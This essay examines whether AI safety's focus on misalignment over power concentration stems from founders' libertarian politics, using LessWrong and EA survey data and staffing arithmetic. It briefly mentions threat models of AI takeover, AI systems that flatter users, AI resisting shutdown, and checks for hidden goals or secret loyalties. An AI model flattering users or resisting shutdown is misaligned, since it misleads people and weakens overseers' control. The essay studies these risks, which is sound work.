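LessWrong's readers have surveyed themselves on and off since 2009. *Survey Results*, the report on the first survey, gives the politics of 138 of the 166 participants, 45 per cent of whom were libertarians. The share fell to 32 per cent in 2011 (*2011 Survey Results*) and 25 per cent in 2014. It was higher in 2022 (*2022 Survey Results*) but back at 25 per cent in the 2023 survey, which had 558 responses (Screwtape 2024, *2023 Survey Results*).

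| Year | People surveyed | Libertarian | Liberal | Socialist or social democratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 45% | 38% | 12% |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 32% | 35% | 27% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 25% | 28% | 39% |
| 2022 | 186 | 34% | 27% | 23% |
| 2023 | 558 | 25% | 32% | 29% |

Libertarians became a smaller part of LessWrong mainly because other people arrived. The number of libertarian respondents rose from 62 in 2009 to 352 in 2011, while the number of socialists rose from 17 to 290. The rise in the libertarian share in 2022 may be due to chance, since so few people answered that the figure could easily be off by seven points in either direction. All the respondents were volunteers, and the labels changed between surveys. When the organisers replaced "socialist" with "social democratic" in 2014, many people who would have called themselves liberals switched. That year's survey also offered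 a longer list of labels, from which more people picked "left-libertarian" than plain "libertarian".

Effective altruists are much further to the left than LessWrong users. *EA Survey 2022* had 3,567 respondents, and about 77 per cent of those who gave their politics were on the left or centre-left. In the 2024 survey, 70 per cent were left-leaning, 12 per cent were in the centre, 7 per cent were libertarian and under 5 per cent were on the right. Libertarians are still a large group on LessWrong. Neither survey is a census of AI safety researchers, though many of them come from these two communities.

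Fear of misaligned AI hardly changed on LessWrong as the libertarian share fell, though it should have faded if libertarian politics had sustained it. The 2011 survey asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90 per cent of humanity before 2100, and 16.5 per cent chose unfriendly AI. In 2014 the figure was 16.2 per cent. Slightly more people chose an engineered pandemic in 2011, and the gap was wider in 2014, so misalignment wasn't the top answer even among LessWrong's readers. Dictatorship wasn't an option, and it wouldn't have counted because it needn't kill so many people, so the answers don't show how readers ranked misalignment against power concentration.

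A reader's analysis of 822 responses to the 2011 survey comes closer to explaining who feared AI. The reader measured people's ties to the community by their standing on the site, how long they had been members and how much they had read of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's series of essays. People with stronger ties were more likely to choose unfriendly AI as the greatest risk. They were also more likely to be libertarian, but almost entirely because early members had come from Overcoming Bias, whose readers were fairly libertarian. When the reader left out length of membership, the link with libertarianism disappeared but the link with fear of AI remained.

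The 2014 survey allows a more direct comparison. It asked people to rate the mission of Yudkowsky's institute from 1 to 5, and its organisers published a long list of correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Support for the mission had a correlation of 0.29 with thinking that someone now alive will reach the age of 1,000, and 0.22 with thinking that people frozen after death can be revived. Its correlation with support for a basic income was only 0.11, and the libertarian version would suggest a negative correlation. The list, which went down to correlations of about 0.1, included none between support for the mission and opinions about taxes or the minimum wage.

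These figures fit the transhumanist version better than the libertarian one. People who hoped for very long lives were somewhat more likely to support work on misalignment, while opinions about economics made little difference. But the Sequences also argued for freezing the dead and for a particular interpretation of quantum mechanics, and accepting that interpretation correlated with support for the institute about as strongly (0.26). Beliefs about quantum mechanics presumably don't make people afraid of AI, and transhumanist hopes may not have caused the support either. Many respondents had probably read one persuasive author and agreed with him about several things.

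The same influence is visible in the 2009 survey, whose respondents could choose between Yudkowsky's and Hanson's accounts of the singularity. Eighty-five sided with Yudkowsky, who was the main writer on the site where they were voting, and 29 with Hanson. Only 62 people in the whole survey described themselves as libertarians, so at least 23 of Yudkowsky's supporters did not.

### Whether the priority was inherited

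The priority remained after the libertarian share of the community that first adopted it had declined. Perhaps it never depended on politics, and newcomers of all kinds found the arguments convincing. Or politics may have produced it at the start, and later members took it over from earlier ones after that influence was gone.

A simple model shows how inheritance could work. Suppose that politics made all the founders put misalignment first and has had no influence since. In each new generation, 80 per cent of members take their ranking from the previous generation, and the other 20 per cent judge for themselves and split evenly. If each person who defers copies one older member at random, the share putting misalignment first falls to 90 per cent in the second generation, 82 per cent in the third and 66 per cent in the sixth, then approaches 50 per cent. If those who defer all adopt the majority's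 opinion instead, the share falls to 90 per cent and stays there.

Deference to a consensus can therefore preserve a priority indefinitely, whatever produced it, so the priority's persistence is weak evidence about its origin. In this model, the ranking would be just as stable if the founders had reached it by excellent reasoning.

People who worked through the arguments themselves are better evidence. Kosoy did not idealize free markets and Christiano no longer expected a sudden takeover, but both still put misalignment first. This suggests that the priority has support apart from the founders' politics. A critic could reply that Christiano kept the conclusion after dropping one of the main arguments for it, as people often do with inherited beliefs. But this reply works only if his new arguments are bad, and the critic would have to read them to judge that.

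There is better evidence that members inherited a list of problems to consider. Rethink Priorities, which runs the effective altruism survey, once asked respondents which other causes the community should prioritise. Preventing authoritarianism and safeguarding democracy was among the most common suggestions in 442 classifiable replies. So some members of a left-leaning community thought something close to power concentration was missing from its priorities. Rethink Priorities also found that support for causes concerned with the long-term future, which include AI risk, rose with people's involvement in the community. People may come to understand or conform to the community's views as they become more involved, and those who already cared about these causes may also have become more involved.

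Both readings may therefore be partly right. Newcomers may judge the case for misalignment fairly but inherit the list of problems they compare it with.

### How the field maintains agreement

Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) studied this process in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. An epistemic culture is the habits and institutions a group uses to decide what it knows. The researchers identify four ways ideas develop and spread in AI safety: online community-building through career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

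A student who asks for career advice may learn which problems are most pressing before learning how anyone ranked them. The student then sees the same ranking on the forums, and perhaps later in the hiring decisions of people who took the same advice. According to the abstract for a talk by Ahmed at CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, community members have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations. A government that consults all three may think people agree independently when they learned the ranking in the same place.

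A prize for criticism can encourage some kinds of disagreement more than others. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its mind about AI. One of the main estimates it wanted people to challenge was the chance of catastrophe from losing control of an AI. Entrants could win by showing that misalignment was much less dangerous than the fund believed, but they had less reason to argue that the fund was looking at the wrong danger.

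Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, draws on Ahmed and colleagues' study to describe a field held together by close networks, shared jargon and trust in people's reputations, and warns that it could become a monoculture. Navaie also checked ten alignment papers for independent confirmation of their main claims, such as a replication or an outside audit, and found none, though nine discussed their own limitations seriously. The sample is small and Navaie coded it alone, but it suggests that researchers are more willing to admit doubt than to have outsiders test their results.

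Part of the reason is that the field grew up outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own institutions, researchers avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths. For example, a political scientist on a hiring committee might have asked early on why nobody was studying coups.

Ahmed and colleagues deliberately paid little attention to other communities, so their study can't show that AI safety is more closed than comparable fields. The idea of an epistemic culture comes from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina's work on particle physicists and molecular biologists, who have their own networks and jargon. Such networks and jargon would also spread a true belief. They explain how a ranking of priorities could survive without most members checking it, but they have no particular connection with libertarianism.

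### Other explanations for the ranking

Technical training is one of the more plausible alternatives to politics as an explanation of the field's priorities. In the 2011 LessWrong survey, about a third of respondents worked in or studied computing and 16 per cent were in the hard sciences, compared with 6 per cent in the social sciences. People with these technical skills can start work on misalignment right away, whereas preventing a coup requires knowledge of armies, courts and constitutions. The researcher who asked Critch how technical work would help was raising this difficulty. Training can't be the whole explanation, since Wiener was a mathematician but put the misuse of machines by rulers first.

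Expected timelines might also matter. Someone who thinks superintelligence is five years away may doubt that legislatures can do anything useful in time, and turn to technical work. But the same person could worry more about whoever is in office. On LessWrong, the median guess for the date of the singularity moved from 2067 in the 2009 survey to 2080 in 2011 and 2090 in 2014, while the share most afraid of unfriendly AI was almost the same in 2014 as in 2011. People's estimates of how likely alignment is to fail probably affect their ranking more than their timelines do, because power concentration becomes the larger danger only if AI is likely to obey.

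Employers and funders can influence which opinions people voice and which projects survive. Ngo's history is the best evidence about employers, though much of it comes from his own memory and his interpretation of colleagues' motives. The evidence about funders is closer to a natural experiment. Thiel, a libertarian, supported Yudkowsky's institute in its early years. From about 2015 the field's largest donor was Open Philanthropy, whose money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz pledged $20 million to help the Democrats in the 2016 election. Misalignment remained the field's top priority even though its main source of money had changed from a libertarian to a supporter of the Democrats.

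Holden Karnofsky is a more informative example than a donor who already agreed with the field. In 2012, before he led Open Philanthropy, he published a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute that rejected its main arguments and advised against giving it money. By 2016 he had changed his mind about the importance of AI risk. He credited this partly to long conversations with people in the effective altruism community, whose judgement he had come to trust more, so his conversion involved both argument and deference.

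## What the explanation can change about research priorities

Karnofsky began to take AI risk seriously partly because he had come to trust people who already did. Donors and researchers often rely on trust in this way, since few can check every argument before deciding what to support. A political explanation of the field's ranking can't show which danger is greater, but it can affect how far they defer to the field, where they look for missing arguments, what they conclude from the neglect of a problem, and whose values they use to rank the dangers. None of these uses commits the genetic fallacy, though each has a limit.

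### Deferring to the field

A donor who puts misalignment first only because the field does should become less confident after hearing a good political explanation, by roughly the amount in the earlier credence calculation. The donor should also ask how many separate judgements the field's agreement represents. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is still the largest funder. According to *two coefficient givings beat one twice as big* (2026), it gives AI safety at least ten times as much as almost any other donor. If it chose many of its grantees partly because they put misalignment first, their agreement adds little evidence beyond its own opinion.

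Deferring less to the field doesn't justify deferring more to its critics, who may also have learned their ranking of dangers from one another. A donor who trusts neither side has to examine the arguments or find someone with no stake in the answer. A bias in the field's ranking also doesn't necessarily make its technical findings less reliable.

### Arguments that nobody developed

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists often pick the best theory they have thought of when the same evidence would support a better one that hasn't occurred to them. For example, Charles Darwin supposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and carry the body's features to the next generation. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both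 grow from the same inherited material.

Bostrom had named dictatorship as a danger by 2002, so the founders of AI safety weren't quite in Darwin's position. But they didn't work out the details, and the political explanation suggests which details to look for. Libertarians who trusted successful firms would have overlooked ways for a company to dominate an economy. People who wanted to be rid of politics would have had little to say about how legislatures, courts and the press could keep their power.

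There seem to be gaps in both places. Rose Hadshar, who wrote 80,000 Hours' guide to power concentration, listed some of them in *New 80k problem profile*, a post announcing the guide. One was how AI could stop people from understanding what is going on, so that they fail to resist a loss of power. Hadshar thought a society that lost the ability to understand events might soon lose everything else, but found "surprisingly little analysis" of how this could happen.

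A commenter then pointed out an economic argument missing from the guide, which Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes on LessWrong, had made in a 2019 essay. Companies stop growing partly because it becomes harder to get employees with different interests to work together. Copies of one AI might not have different interests, so a company or state that used them could keep growing. Hadshar had some doubts about this, since an organisation of identical minds might be less inventive and make the same mistake everywhere at once. But whether or not the argument is right, it had been public for years, and Hadshar, who wrote the main introduction to the subject, hadn't been aware of it.

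Thinking about power can also change how researchers see their work on misalignment. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) discusses AI systems that draw each user into a private picture of the world, for instance by flattering them. Training a system not to do this could help people keep their influence over society. But a developer who can make an AI override what some users believe gains a kind of power over those users. *Position* (2026) warns that the alignment community is unintentionally building a toolkit for censors. It doesn't call for ending alignment research, partly because of reported cases in which faulty alignment drove users to suicide.

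These gaps are weak evidence that politics caused them. Hardly anyone would have worried about chatbots that flatter their users in 2005, whatever their politics. An undeveloped argument may also turn out to be a bad one. If several years of work on corporate dominance showed that competition limits AI companies' power, the field would have been right to spend little time on the problem, even if the founders had only been lucky.

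### What neglect implies

Few people work on power concentration, and a newcomer might conclude that those who looked into it decided it mattered less than other problems. Whether that is sensible depends on how the field came to divide its staff among problems.

Suppose 1,000 people work on misalignment and 40 on power concentration. Suppose also that the value of the work on each problem is a weight multiplied by the natural logarithm of the number of people doing it. The weight combines how likely the problem is, how bad it would be and how much research can help. Every doubling of staff then adds the same value, so if the weights are equal, going from 40 people to 80 achieves as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. One more person adds about the weight divided by the number of people already working on the problem.

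If the field had assigned people by careful assessment, it would have kept moving them to wherever the next person could do most, until no move helped. The ratio of weight to staff would then be the same for both problems. Since 1,000 people work on misalignment and 40 on power concentration, misalignment must have 25 times the weight. A newcomer who trusts the assessment can therefore infer from the staffing how the field weighs the two problems.

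If politics set the split, newcomers can't infer the weights from the staffing and have to use their own estimates. Suppose a newcomer gives misalignment five times the weight of power concentration. With 1,000 people working on misalignment and 40 on power concentration, one more person is worth 5/1,000, or 0.005, on misalignment and 1/40, or 0.025, on power concentration. That person is worth five times as much on power concentration, even though the newcomer thinks misalignment is the larger risk. The newcomer would still want most people to work on misalignment, since the best division of the 1,040 would be about 867 to 173.

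Many people will partly trust the split. A newcomer who thinks there is an even chance the split came from careful assessment could average the field's 25 with their own 5 to get 15.

| Chance that careful assessment set the split | Weight of misalignment (power concentration = 1) | Value of the next person on power concentration (misalignment = 1) | Best number on power concentration, out of 1,040 |
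|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 173 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 2.5 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 65 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 1.25 | 50 |
| 1 | 25 | 1 | 40 |

The figures depend on how the newcomer averages. If the newcomer fixed the weight of misalignment at 1 and averaged the two weights for power concentration, the middle row would show 3 instead of 1.7. Politics may also have distorted a careful assessment without replacing it. If that bias doubled the staff ratio, the implied weight would be 12.5 to 1.

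The political explanation doesn't always favour power concentration. A newcomer who gives misalignment 50 times the weight of power concentration, in a field split 25 to 1, would think the next person is worth twice as much on misalignment. Treating the field's split as evidence of the right weight would make this newcomer more interested in power concentration. Learning that politics set the split would remove that evidence and so strengthen the case for working on misalignment.

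A field can also neglect a problem for reasons unrelated to politics or the problem's importance. Researchers who think alignment comes first might have few people working on power concentration now and plan to add more later. They might also think that constitutional lawyers, competition regulators and political scientists are already handling the problem. 80,000 Hours accepts that many people work against concentrated power in general, but says very few of them consider what AI could do.

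### How many people work on each problem

80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* cites a 2025 count of 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI. About 600 did technical research, and the rest worked on policy, forecasting and similar subjects. The count included only organisations that describe their work as AI safety, and 80,000 Hours thinks the number of people focused on the most important risks is a few thousand. By comparison, the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

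80,000 Hours knows of a few dozen people, at a handful of organisations, who work on power concentration caused by AI, not all of them full-time. As of September 2025 it knew of only one public round of grants for this work, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately.

The illustrative figures are therefore about the right size, but they make the two groups look more separate than they are. The 1,100 include people who study regulation or biological weapons, and some technical work helps with both dangers, such as checking models for hidden goals or protecting them from tampering. If a tenth of the 1,000 people in the example did that work, power concentration would in effect have 140 people, and the next person's advantage there would fall from 5 to about 1.4.

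Both groups are also small compared with the companies building AI. Olson (2026) suggests in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. A donor who worries about both dangers might do more good by bringing in new people than by moving existing researchers from one problem to the other.

### The case for working on power concentration

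80,000 Hours argues that with an AI workforce, the person in charge of a large project would no longer need the cooperation of many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Ordinary people would also lose influence if AI did their jobs. They could no longer strike, and a government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to care whether its citizens were healthy or educated.

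80,000 Hours thinks people could prevent this, partly because almost everyone would lose from it, including most people who are powerful today. It suggests training AI systems to obey the law, protecting whistleblowers and writing government contracts that stop any one company from gaining too much influence. In a December 2025 interview with Qureshi, Hadshar preferred measures that would help no matter how the danger arose. For example, legislators, judges and investigative journalists, as well as presidents and chief executives, should have the best AI systems, and the public should know what AI companies can do and what deals they are making.

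A member of Coefficient Giving's staff went further in a comment on *New 80k problem profile*, saying that the risk of power concentration "seems equal or greater to me than AI takeover risk". The commenter wasn't sure that the field's old focus on misalignment had held up, and hoped to see ten times as many people usefully working on power concentration by 2027. This is one person's opinion, but the commenter's team could pay for people to change careers. If Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, came to agree, the field's staffing could change quickly.

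### Low tractability and the risk of backfiring

Power concentration may be too hard to prevent. If one company had exclusive use of AI far better than anyone else's, it might be able to remove any safeguard it disliked. The people with the most to gain are already powerful and could hide what they were doing. 80,000 Hours replies that so few people have tried to prevent power concentration that nobody knows what would work.

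That is a good reason for some people to try, but it doesn't make the problem a good choice for everyone. If the newcomer's 5 to 1 compared only the size of the two risks, and research on misalignment was also five times as likely to help, the true ratio of weights would be 25 to 1, and working on power concentration would lose its advantage. The logarithm may also exaggerate what the first people to arrive can do. The Coefficient Giving commenter expected the first 50 people to have a rough time, because much of their work would be finding out what needs doing.

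Some of this work could do harm. A detailed study of how to seize a country might give someone the idea. If everyone believed that everyone else was after control, they might try to get it first. Government oversight of AI companies could prevent a coup by a chief executive but make one by a president easier. In the interview with Qureshi, Hadshar worried that checking AI systems for secret loyalties might also just move the risk from one group to another.

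If a project has a 60 per cent chance of doing a certain amount of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing as much harm, its expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, a fifth of what it would be if success were certain. That would again cancel a fivefold advantage. The real probabilities are unknown, but 80,000 Hours is worried enough to advise most people to keep the problem in mind and leave direct work on it to those well placed to do it.

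Work on misalignment can backfire too. Ngo described alignment research that helped companies build more capable AI, and a dictator would benefit from any method that made an AI more obedient. If someone values work on power concentration less because it might backfire, a fair comparison requires them to consider doing the same for work on misalignment.

Concentrated power might make other disasters less likely. A company with no rivals could take its time over safety, and if only one group had the most dangerous systems, fewer people could use them to design a biological weapon. 80,000 Hours answers that companies and governments might take terrible risks to become that group. It also thinks regulation, international agreements and better alignment methods could reduce these dangers without giving anyone so much power.

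### Whose values set the ranking

Another commenter on *New 80k problem profile* was not very worried about power concentration, even if people were careless about it. The commenter argued that people soon run out of things they want for themselves, so a ruler with the resources of whole galaxies would have plenty to spare for everyone else. 80,000 Hours accepts that life under such a ruler could be comfortable, but thinks this future would probably be bad, partly because most people would have no say in it. People could agree on how likely this future is but disagree about how much effort should go into preventing it.

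Suppose that misalignment and power concentration are equally likely, that research helps equally with both, and that misalignment would kill everyone. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be a fifth as bad as extinction gives misalignment five times the weight of power concentration, as the newcomer above does. Someone who thinks it would be as bad as extinction gives the two problems equal weight, and so concludes that one more person would do 25 times as much good working on power concentration as on misalignment. Someone who thinks it would be only a fiftieth as bad concludes that one more person would do twice as much good working on misalignment.

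The philosopher Helen Longino argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that values enter science through assumptions that researchers share and therefore don't notice. She thought researchers needed criticism from people who don't share those assumptions, and had to respond to it. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Philip Kitcher proposed that research priorities should match what ordinary people would choose together after learning the relevant facts and listening to each other. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in a 2023 editorial in *Science*, "AI safety on whose terms?", that technologists alone shouldn't decide which AI risks count.

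If the founders' politics or transhumanist hopes supplied some of the values behind the ranking, people who don't share those values needn't accept it. For example, much of the case for treating extinction as uniquely bad depends on how much the lives of possible future people matter. Someone who gives those lives less importance isn't committing the genetic fallacy, because they aren't claiming that anything the founders said about AI is false. They could find the assumption about future lives by reading Bostrom's arithmetic, but knowing about the founders' hopes gives them a reason to look for it.

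The public seems to have different priorities. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports a 2025 poll in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. Job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance ranked fairly high. But the poll can't show what people would choose under Kitcher's conditions, because respondents hadn't first studied the arguments together.

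It's also unclear whether AI safety could adopt the public's concerns while keeping its own. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that a popular movement might drop existential risk. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thinks Congress will pass laws on AI anyway, and that those laws will leave out the concerns of researchers who stay out of politics.

Values can't settle every part of the ranking. Whether an AI would resist being switched off doesn't depend on what voters care about, and voting to ignore misalignment wouldn't reduce the danger from it.

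### Whether existential risk distracts from present harms

Some critics think that worrying about existential risk does harm now, because it draws attention away from false information, loss of privacy and unfair treatment by AI systems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets this out as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts people from present harms.

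Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the first premise. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains this better than warnings about extinction do. Executives have also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. In California, the governor signed several laws on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk. As for the second premise, attention to one danger can lead people to notice others.

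They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported but accept some trade-offs. For instance, someone worried about present harms might prioritize removing biased material from training data, while someone worried about superintelligence might think it useless.

Their conclusion is convincing for public attention, which can grow to include more than one problem. Silva and Oduro's figures fit it, since ethics papers kept roughly the same share of AI conference papers while the number of safety papers multiplied. The conclusion is less convincing for research staff and funding. Someone who spends a year on misalignment can't spend the same year studying surveillance, and a foundation can't spend the same money on both. But the critics have to show that these people and grants would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. Many safety researchers might have taken ordinary software jobs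 instead.

Swoboda and colleagues use "existential risk" to mean human extinction, so their conclusion doesn't cover whether misalignment takes attention away from the risk of a permanent dictatorship. Researchers in the field are also scarce, and one who isn't working on misalignment could well be working on power concentration, so these two problems compete more directly than misalignment and present harms do.

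### Applying the same test to everyone's motives

Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. A critic who rejected the paper for that reason would make the tobacco industry's mistake, since the paper gives evidence that anyone can check. Uuk's job is still a good reason to check whether the authors chose their examples fairly.

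Hadshar's case for work on power concentration deserves the same check. Hadshar works at Forethought, one of the few organisations that study the problem, and would probably benefit if more people thought it important. But the guide advises most readers not to work on the problem directly, and someone writing only to recruit people would not give that advice.

Critics of AI safety also have interests. Researchers who study present harms compete with AI safety researchers for grants, jobs and the attention of officials, and a socialist may welcome the claim that libertarians led a field astray. Worsnip's argument about convenient beliefs applies to these critics as much as to the field's founders. If both sides' opinions are equally convenient, a reader who relied on neither has no reason to move towards one side, so they have to compare the evidence for each danger.

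Even people in the field are suspicious of AI companies. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, which tests AI models, said in a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts quoted by Transformer that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might think something was going wrong. The companies' requests for regulation have raised similar doubts. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one.

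VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giant companies can afford and start-ups can't.

Part of this charge is about motive. Such rules could well suit Anthropic, but Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training, including Anthropic's, and the company has delayed training its next model by six weeks. These facts count somewhat in Amodei's favour, though a short delay may not cost much and a company can safely support strict rules that it expects Congress to reject. Sacks's opinion also suits his interests, since he is a venture capitalist and investors in start-ups tend to do better when regulation is light.

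Sacks also argued that compliance costs are fixed, so a large company with one family of models can absorb them, but they would be too high for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use. This could be true even if Amodei is sincere. Congress could check by asking what the audits would cost, and could exempt small developers if the costs were too high. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, because people can download them and customise them until few safeguards are left.

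If Sacks is right about the costs, rules meant to prevent misalignment could leave fewer companies in control of AI and make power concentration more likely. Supporters should count that against the rules, regardless of who proposed them or why. Congress could reduce the problem by paying for small firms' audits, or by charging every developer a fee proportional to its revenue.
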